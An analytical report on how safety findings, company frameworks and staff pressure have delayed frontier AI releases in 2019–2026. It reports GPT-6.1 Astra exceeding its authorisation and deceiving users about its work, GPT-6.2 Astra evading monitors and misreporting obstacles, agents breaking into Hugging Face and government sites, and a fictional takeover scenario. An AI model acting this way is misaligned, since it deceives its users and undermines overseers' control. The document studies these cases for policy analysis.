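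OpenAI added an exception for competition when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

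The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves less once the same dangerous capability is available elsewhere. OpenAI's refusal to release a hacking tool does little to protect a hospital if attackers can use a competitor's. The weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, and it makes that decision while losing customers to that competitor.

A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures, and it would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. The main text still committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

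Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, removed that unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do whatever other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the strictest safeguards are now recommendations. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The policy still provides for delay if Anthropic itself judges that it has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

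Neither change has visibly shortened a hold. In its announcements about Astra, OpenAI did not mention lowering its requirements in response to a competitor. Anthropic restricted its first Mythos model less than three months after dropping the pledge and held back other models later in the year.

Anthropic's removal of the pledge makes such holds easier to abandon. If the company had kept the pledge and then launched a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it could have faced a penalty under California's SB 53. It now has more freedom to launch early without breaking its framework, so it could respond to a competitor's release by ending a hold that the old policy would have required.

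### Dated holds since 2019

Companies were holding back models before any of these frameworks existed. The table lists the main cases.

| Model | Stated reason | Planned general release | Actual general release | Access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version (announced 14 February 2019) | Malicious uses, such as mass-produced misleading text | None published | 5 November 2019 | Smaller versions, in stages |
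| GPT-4 (trained by August 2022) | Safety testing and improvement | None published | 14 March 2023 | Outside testers, then users of Microsoft's Bing |
| OpenAI's open-weight model (held 11 July 2025) | Further safety tests | Week of 14 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | None for the public |
| First Claude Mythos (announced April 2026) | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | None | None planned; the public got Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 | Selected organisations |
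| GPT-6 Astra (delay announced August and September 2026) | Critical cyber capability | Not published | In the days after 3 September 2026 | Selected organisations from 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (held 28 September 2026) | Exceeding its instructions and misreporting its actions | October 2026 | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and smaller models |
| Gemini 4 Argon (held 30 September 2026) | Safety concerns | Not published | No date at the time of the announcement | A limited group |
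| New Anthropic models (disclosed 30 November 2026) | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | Not published | Once the classifiers improve | Not disclosed |

Only two of the eight cases have a known planned release date. For the open-weight model, Sam Altman said on Friday 11 July that OpenAI had meant to launch the following week. The model came out 18 to 22 days late, depending on which day of that week OpenAI had planned. Altman explained that the weights could not be taken back once they were public, which makes testing before release more important than for a model OpenAI runs on its own computers.

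OpenAI had already postponed the same model in June, when Altman attributed the delay to an unexpected research advance that he said would be worth the wait. Counting the whole wait from the original plan in the spring as a safety delay would therefore include time that OpenAI spent improving the product.

The delays to GPT-2 and GPT-4 are even harder to measure. OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it, but had set no earlier release date. Two graduate students had built and published a similar model by August 2019, so withholding GPT-2 after that could have prevented little misuse. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training ended, and spent much of that time making the model more useful as well as safer. The GPT-4 system card reports that forecasters hired by OpenAI thought a further six-month delay would make competitors less likely to speed up,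 but OpenAI launched without it.

Anthropic's latest release delays had no published length either. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, "pushing back some model launches", after finding that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. Johnson reports a six-week delay, but the quoted passage on these releases contains no figure, and the six weeks may refer to a pretraining run that Anthropic also postponed.

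Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This is unusual because most holds in the table kept a model from customers but are not known to have restricted the developer's own staff.

### Limited release as a substitute for waiting

A company can give a model a limited release instead of a general one. Anthropic did this with the first Mythos model, which it did not plan to offer to the public.

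Anthropic released a comparable model, Fable 5, to the public six to ten weeks later, depending on which day in April one counts from. The company considered Fable 5 suitable for the public because it had stronger safeguards. If those safeguards were the last thing to be ready, the interval is a rough estimate of the delay they caused. But Fable 5 was also a newer model, and Anthropic may have needed some of that time to develop it.

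On 30 September, Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now and release it only to a limited group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This restriction, like the one on Mythos, had no published end date.

OpenAI restricted access to some of Astra's abilities as well as to the model itself. By the week after the first organisations received it, OpenAI's page for business customers, *GPT‑6 Astra*, listed it as available in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API. But the generally available version refused advanced security tasks, such as writing a sample attack to prove that a flaw is real.

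Withholding one ability probably let OpenAI release the rest of the model sooner. If every function had needed safeguards fit for public use, customers who only wanted help with spreadsheets might have waited longer. But the arrangement disadvantaged security teams. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing vulnerabilities. Monitoring could also interrupt ordinary work, especially when an agent ran for a long time. Some customers therefore waited longer for the abilities they wanted than Astra's general release date suggests.

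### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be better than GPT-6 Astra at completing long tasks without human help. It planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex in October, and Gangwar thought it might have announced the launch at its developer conference on 29 September. The day before the conference, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company confirmed the report.

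Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised. It used outside tools and services and went beyond its assignments without asking permission. The other measured whether the model reported its work accurately, and it showed "higher levels of deception" about what it had and hadn't done.

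The faults are connected to the improvement OpenAI wanted. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent agent is more useful, but it may also try to get round restrictions that someone put there on purpose. If it then hides what it did, the user may not discover the problem until it has caused damage.

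Both tests measured the model's behaviour, whereas the thresholds in OpenAI's framework are based on capability. The framework was still relevant, because OpenAI's safeguards for a model with Critical cyber capability must cover unauthorised actions. But Jain said more loosely that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". That bar was also high because the model was compared with GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI launched Astra less than four weeks earlier, one of the improvements it emphasised was staying within authorised limits.

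News organisations disagreed about whether the decision was a delay or a cancellation. The Associated Press described it as a delay prompted by concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Gangwar called it a cancellation but thought OpenAI might still launch the model later. OpenAI eventually moved on to GPT-6.2.

The hold applied to only one model in the 6.1 series, and OpenAI kept releasing others. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) mentions two more, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI published Terra's safety report, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 26 October.

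### The 17 to 47 days

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. Since OpenAI never named a day in October for GPT-6.1 Astra, the length of the wait is a range:

17 November − 31 October = 17 days

17 November − 1 October = 47 days

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- OpenAI would have launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October if it had passed the tests. A shortage of computing capacity or an ordinary fault could have pushed the launch into November anyway.
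- The October launch would have been a general release. If OpenAI had begun with selected organisations, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, most customers would have received the model some days later.
- GPT-6.2 Astra was an adequate replacement. A customer who wanted something only GPT-6.1 Astra did well may still be waiting.
- The cancellation did not change the date of GPT-6.2. If OpenAI moved staff to the newer model and finished it early, the range understates how long customers would otherwise have waited for GPT-6.2's abilities to be replaced in turn, and gives no credit for the earlier arrival.

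The last assumption matters most for later models. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received the model on 26 October, four weeks after the cancellation became public. OpenAI had probably been working on it already, since four weeks is a short time to start a new flagship model and get it ready for outside testers. If so, customers lost one release in a series and the next arrived at roughly its usual time. But OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models in the week before the cancellation, for a related reason, and that pause could have delayed GPT-6.2.

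The hold lengthened the interval between OpenAI's leading models. Without it, GPT-6.1 Astra would have followed GPT-6 Astra after 28 to 58 days. Instead, customers waited 75 days for GPT-6.2 Astra, although they could use GPT-6 Astra throughout.

Judging by SecureBio's dates, OpenAI also repaired a fault without an obvious delay to the release. In one of its tests, SecureBio asks a model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The corrected model refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

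SecureBio had the model for 15 weekdays before that report, compared with six for GPT-5.5 in April. The longer period gave OpenAI time to respond to the finding and SecureBio time to test the fix. The classifiers blocked all the requests even before the fix, so the public would have had some protection if OpenAI had launched earlier.

### Evidence that safety was the main reason

OpenAI had commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, that model scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of performance, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. GPT-6 Astra led on some other tests, but a stronger product would still have helped OpenAI compete. OpenAI also gave up the chance to present a stronger product to developers at its conference.

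The cancellation was also embarrassing for OpenAI, because customers learned that one of its models had deceived the people testing it, shortly after the company had disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission. OpenAI had never publicly promised the model for October, so if it had only wanted more time to improve the product, it could have kept quiet.

Anthropic's limits on how its own staff use its models support the same conclusion. A developer that restricts internal use loses the model's help with research, and customers don't notice the restriction. Amodei called the company's delays to both internal and external deployment "costly".

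Outside experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a manufacturer to sell. Baronchelli added that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford also approved of the decision but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process.

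### Computing cost, product quality and publicity

OpenAI charges software developers $8 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra. Rojas reported that the newer model also scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Keverenge notes that OpenAI had focused on lowering costs since September. Waiting for GPT-6.2 may therefore have benefited OpenAI financially, but GPT-6.1 Astra's running costs are unknown, and nothing in the public record shows that they influenced the decision.

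Cost is a more plausible partial explanation for the limits on Mythos. Anthropic priced the first version at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. A model that expensive to run would have been hard to offer to millions of subscribers. But Anthropic didn't sell it to every business willing to pay, which it could still have done.

Safety measures themselves use computing capacity, so the two explanations can overlap. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimated that monitoring its internal training and testing added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitored. If monitoring customers cost the same, a data centre that could serve 120 requests without it would serve 100 with it:

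120 ÷ 1.2 = 100

A developer might delay a release because it didn't have enough hardware to monitor everyone's use of the model. OpenAI monitors customers' use of Astra when the model works with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost", but hasn't given a percentage.

It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety or for product quality. Few customers would pay for an agent that ignores their instructions and lies about the result, even if it never did anything dangerous. But OpenAI has released models with other faults. Early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra complained that it got stuck in loops, stopped before finishing tasks and gave confusing answers. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the experience could still be better. If quality had been the only concern, OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra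 too and corrected it later.

GPT-6.2 Astra's safety results raise a question about how consistently OpenAI applies its standard for release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the launch system card, which found that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was better at evading some monitoring and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work, and inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

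The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, which would explain why OpenAI released that model and not GPT-6.1 Astra. The company may also have become more willing to accept the fault after missing its October date. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to tell, but OpenAI's public explanation of the cancellation described GPT-6.1 Astra's results without giving its scores.

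Publicity could have influenced when and how companies announced their holds. OpenAI's decision became public one day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, and Google announced its own restriction the day after the meeting. Jain gave the *Wall Street Journal* an interview, so OpenAI cooperated with the story. Describing a model as too dangerous for general release can also advertise how powerful it is, and critics accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-2 in 2019. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

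Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to show that responsible practices are possible and to use market pressure to spread them to other companies. A company sincerely motivated by safety could want attention for holding back a model, because competitors can't follow an example they don't know about. But wanting to influence others also gives companies a reason to publicise the models they hold back more than the ones they release with known faults, so public announcements alone are a poor guide to how often safety concerns change a launch date.

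## What safety staff can do to delay a release

Safety staff at AI companies can rarely stop a release themselves. They can test a model, refuse to approve it, appeal to executives or directors, threaten to leave, speak publicly or report to a regulator. Test results have the clearest record of delaying models. There is no good evidence that resignations or open letters have delayed any particular model, even when they drew wide attention.

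| Route | Case | Effect on a release date |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | October launch cancelled; replacement 17 to 47 days later |
| Test result | GPT-4o, May 2024 | None |
| Sign-off | Google's Bard, March 2023 | None |
| Appeal to executives | Warnings about monitoring at OpenAI, 2026 | None |
| Appeal to the board | Removal of Sam Altman, November 2023 | No known effect on a model; an app store opened at least 41 days late |
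| Threat to leave | OpenAI president's political donation, 2026 | None; the dispute was about money |
| Public resignation | OpenAI's alignment team, May 2024 | None known |
| Report to a regulator | Complaint about OpenAI's staff contracts, 2024 | None known |
| Open letter | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | None that can be traced |

### Test results

A bad test result is hard for executives to ignore because the company's own safety framework may require a specific response. It also gives them a reason for the delay that they can explain to customers and investors. Test results led OpenAI to delay GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 and to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that the August delay could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

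Testers have much less influence when executives fix the launch date before the tests begin. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests into one week to meet the launch date. Employees complained, and one said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

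The complaints therefore did not delay the release of GPT-4o. OpenAI spent that week testing for catastrophic risk under its then-new Preparedness Framework. Outside experts had been trying versions of the model for much longer.

More time might not have changed the decision to release GPT-4o. The Wall Street Journal reported that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. But OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk "medium" in its published safety report, and its framework permitted release at that level.

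### Google's reviewers before and after ChatGPT

If a product can't launch without a reviewer's approval, the reviewer can delay it by doing nothing. This gives the reviewer more power than an adviser has, but only as long as executives keep the rule.

Google had chatbots well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its researchers described one called Meena in January 2020, and the company presented a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives repeatedly refused requests from two of the chatbot's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, to give outsiders access. The executives said the program didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both researchers left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

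ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and to speed up its ethics reviews. Google opened Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, to the public on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch.

Two of Google's reviewers tried to stop Bard's launch that month because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, but Google launched it. The New York Times reported that their director, Jen Gennai, removed their recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment should proceed, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions in the assessment and added more risks to it.

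About 22 months passed between the presentation of LaMDA and the launch of Bard. Safety review probably accounts for part of that time, but Google had never announced an earlier date and had other reasons to wait. A chatbot that invented facts could damage trust in Google's search engine, and one that answered questions directly could reduce clicks on its advertisements. Google's leaders told staff in December 2022 that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up did. The reviewers' objections had carried more weight when they matched these commercial interests, and similar objections no longer stopped a launch once ChatGPT made waiting look like a commercial risk.

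### Appeals to executives and the board

An appeal is most likely to delay a release when it reaches someone who controls the schedule and shares the concern. The Wall Street Journal reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, repeatedly delayed planned launches of search and voice features because she thought they weren't ready. OpenAI had intended to start testing GPT-4o's new voice mode with some subscribers in late June 2024, but began on 30 July. It said it needed the extra month partly to make the model better at refusing certain content and partly to prepare its computers for millions of users. Safety therefore explains some of the delay, but probably not all of it.

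Employees without such an ally have found it harder to delay a release. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a shortened New York Times report, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The employees warned that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

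This appeal caused no delay at the time, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the break-in. If better monitoring would have prevented the incident, the company may have lost more time by ignoring the warning than it would have by acting on it, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the extra monitoring would have taken to set up.

Staff can also appeal to the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, a board member and co-leader of the Superalignment team, which researched how to control future superhuman AI. He led the board's push to dismiss Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid", according to Fortune (2024). Altman had lost his job by noon on 17 November, according to Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023). Within five days, OpenAI had agreed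 to bring him back.

The evidence that OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman over safety is weaker than people often suggest. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. There is no sign that the crisis delayed a frontier model, but it probably delayed the GPT Store, an online shop for customised versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to open the store in November 2023 and opened it on 10 January 2024, at least 41 days late, after telling developers that unexpected events had kept it busy.

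The board had more formal power than anyone else at OpenAI because it could replace the person who decided on releases. But it couldn't use that power for long without the support of investors and staff.

### Threats to leave

A threat to leave works when many people make it together, the company can't easily replace them and another employer is ready to hire them. OpenAI's staff met all three conditions in November 2023. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter demanding that the board resign. They threatened to join a new Microsoft research team under Altman, according to Fortune (2023). The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* noted that Sutskever signed too, three days after helping to remove Altman.

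The threat succeeded, but it restored the chief executive the board had judged unfit to lead. Collective pressure helps bring about what most employees want, and safety specialists are a minority. Most staff at a fast-growing company also own shares or options whose value may depend on releasing new products.

OpenAI's employees won another dispute in 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had promised $50 million to a political group that lobbies against AI regulation. Under pressure from staff, he decided not to pay the second half, according to Emarat Al Youm's *Fearing an Exodus of Talent to Anthropic, OpenAI's President Yields* (2026). The original report, Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026), was based on internal Slack messages.

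Brockman could drop the donation without disrupting OpenAI's work. Delaying a flagship model would lose the company sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor, so employees would probably need a much stronger threat to force a delay. Still, the case shows that fear of losing researchers to Anthropic can change an executive's decision. That fear might have more influence if the people threatening to leave were the only ones who could finish a model or certify that it was safe.

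### Resignations and public warnings

An employee who resigns can speak more freely and may attract press coverage that an internal memo would not. But that person can no longer test the model or argue at the next launch meeting, and the decision that prompted the resignation has often already been made.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving, the day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced the following week that she was leaving too. OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

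The resignations couldn't have delayed GPT-4o, and neither OpenAI nor its former staff are known to have attributed a later model's delay to them. They may have had a slower effect by helping prompt OpenAI to create the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May. The committee later gained the authority to delay releases. The timing suggests that public criticism contributed to its creation, but OpenAI said in the same announcement that it had begun training its next frontier model, which may have been why it wanted the committee.

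On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged and the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown. Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company might coordinate a slowdown with its competitors.

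It is hard to say how much of this was due to Coxon. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists several pressures on OpenAI at the time, including other resignations and new disclosures about agents breaking out of their test environments. The company was also so short of computing capacity that it had stopped selling new $200 subscriptions. Less than three weeks later, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The attention may have made executives more willing to accept the bad test results, but OpenAI's public explanation was based on those results.

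David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on 3 October. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to Ifeng's *A Resignation Letter from an OpenAI Veteran* (2026). He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's practice of releasing models and then fixing problems "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He also called for nuclear-level safeguards, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

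OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra 45 days later, and no public evidence suggests that the essay changed the launch date.

### Reports to regulators

A report to a regulator can be effective if the employee has evidence that the company broke a law or its own published commitments. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a serious danger, or a violation of the act, to state or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such concerns and tell the employee each month what the company is doing in response.

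These protections came into force only in January 2026. In the best-known earlier case, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 to investigate OpenAI's staff agreements, alleging that they illegally discouraged employees from talking to regulators. The complaint did not concern a particular model and had no known effect on a release.

Even a well-founded report from staff might not stop a launch in California, where no official can block a release. The European Commission can restrict a model, so a report to it could have more effect. A tip about testing would be most useful weeks before launch, while officials still had time to ask questions.

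Protection also has limits. On 2 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and bypassed its procedures. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, argued that judging whether the dismissals were justified depended crucially on the type of information, which OpenAI had not disclosed. There is no public evidence that the three had gone to a regulator, but the dismissals may still have made their colleagues more cautious about sharing concerns outside the company.

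Whistleblowers could have a larger role if governments set limits on AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that interviews with staff, together with legal protection and harsh penalties, might be enough to check whether a company was obeying limits on how it used its computers, though it still favors auditors with extensive access.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

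On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several competing companies published a joint statement asking the US for a way to pace AI. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to delay a model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of slowing down later rather than a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

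The signatories included some of the people who run these companies. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Saachi Jain, who explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra two months later, was another. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, noted that xAI was conspicuously missing and reproduced a count by Andrew Trask from the first evening:

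| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future", but did not commit to any immediate action. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording was far too mild. Mowshowitz replied that the mild wording had allowed so many senior people to sign.

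Several delays followed the letter, but each had a more direct cause. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) gives the same explanation. In August, the company slowed GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cyber capability. It paused training again in September after agents probed government websites (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). OpenAI didn't attribute any of these decisions to the letter.

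The letter may still have made such decisions easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. An executive who knows that executives at other companies are also worried may be less afraid that holding back a model will look weak. Amodei later used the phrase "pace the frontier" in the titles of two essays calling for legislation. This is evidence that the letter influenced the debate, but it can't be used to estimate how many days a release was delayed.

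### What staff believe, and what the record leaves out

No public survey appears to have asked a representative sample of laboratory staff whether they have tried to delay a release. The signatures are a poor substitute, because an employee could be worried and not sign, or sign without wanting any model delayed. LinkedIn's figures also include many people who don't work on AI models. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, but it asked whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. None thought so. A different answer could have triggered stricter safeguards, so a survey like this also serves as a test of the model.

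Interviews suggest that employees have become more concerned about safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some feared that executives would choose profit. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. People who talk to a reporter are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so these interviews don't show what the typical employee thinks.

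Some of the employees wanted to stop training new models. Others were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would delay general release indefinitely. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The public record probably misses many of the delays that safety staff cause. If a tester finds a fault and an engineer spends a week repairing it, the company may launch a week later without announcing the delay. Staff also have more reason to resign or call a journalist when they fail to get their way than when they succeed, so counting public disputes understates their influence.

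Companies' own accounts may have the opposite bias, because an executive who postpones a model that is expensive to run or not good enough can win praise by attributing the delay to the safety team. Former employees have interests too, and some commenters on Robinson's essay wanted people who resign on principle to disclose how much company stock they hold. Wealth may make it easier to quit, but it has little bearing on whether a warning is accurate.

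### Whether cautious employees should stay

One argument against resigning is that it leaves less cautious people in charge. Suppose six members of a ten-person safety team would advise against a launch. If three of the six resign, the objectors become a minority, with three of the remaining seven members. The company can also choose replacements who are more comfortable with its plans. After Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, the company no longer had a Superalignment team to raise objections.

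But staying achieves little if executives ignore the objections, as they did with the emails about monitoring. Threats to leave also become less credible if nobody ever leaves. And people who leave can strengthen a company they consider more careful. Leike went to Anthropic, which has since held back several models. However, his work there may also help Anthropic compete, which would put pressure on OpenAI to release sooner.

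Departing staff can also influence companies through their choice of next employer. Amodei asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few people have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The evidence for this effect is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and he gives no example of a competitor delaying a model as a result.

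Whether an employee can delay releases more by staying or by leaving probably depends on their job. A researcher with no part in launch decisions loses little influence over release dates by leaving and may gain some by speaking publicly. Someone who runs the tests or writes the launch safety report, as Robinson did, gives up one of the few positions from which staff have been able to delay a model.

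## Training pauses, waiting periods and compute limits

When a developer holds back a finished model, customers wait, but the company's researchers can usually keep using it to build the next one. Slowing training or research could delay the capabilities themselves. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training twice, and Anthropic postponed a pretraining run by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that a single six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. It expects a delay of several months if researchers have to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model.

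### Research during a hold on release

A company can gain a great deal from using its own unreleased models. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in early September. An agent's workday may be worth less than a person's, but a company that relies on agents this heavily benefits from a better model as soon as its staff can use it.

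*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that late release is a poor defence against an AI takeover. It cites *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, that doesn't share its developers' goals. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to Agent-5. A ban on public sale would come too late, because the dangerous steps all happen inside the company. The essay adds that a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand and react to the technology.

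As with approval rules, this argument applies to loss of control more than to misuse by criminals.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026. It had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, after a security incident and signs of dangerous cyber capability convinced it that its safeguards needed to catch up. Models often have access to software tools during reinforcement learning, so they can take harmful actions long before any customer uses them.

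The Chinese business news site Yicai reported that the pause lasted two weeks and that some of the work had resumed by the time of the announcement. OpenAI did not publish a start date. If the full two weeks had passed by 18 August, the pause began no later than 4 August.

Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, which it used to observe the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. But its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, with no restart date, so the two-week figure probably understates the delay to OpenAI's most ambitious training. OpenAI described the episode in mild terms, writing that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

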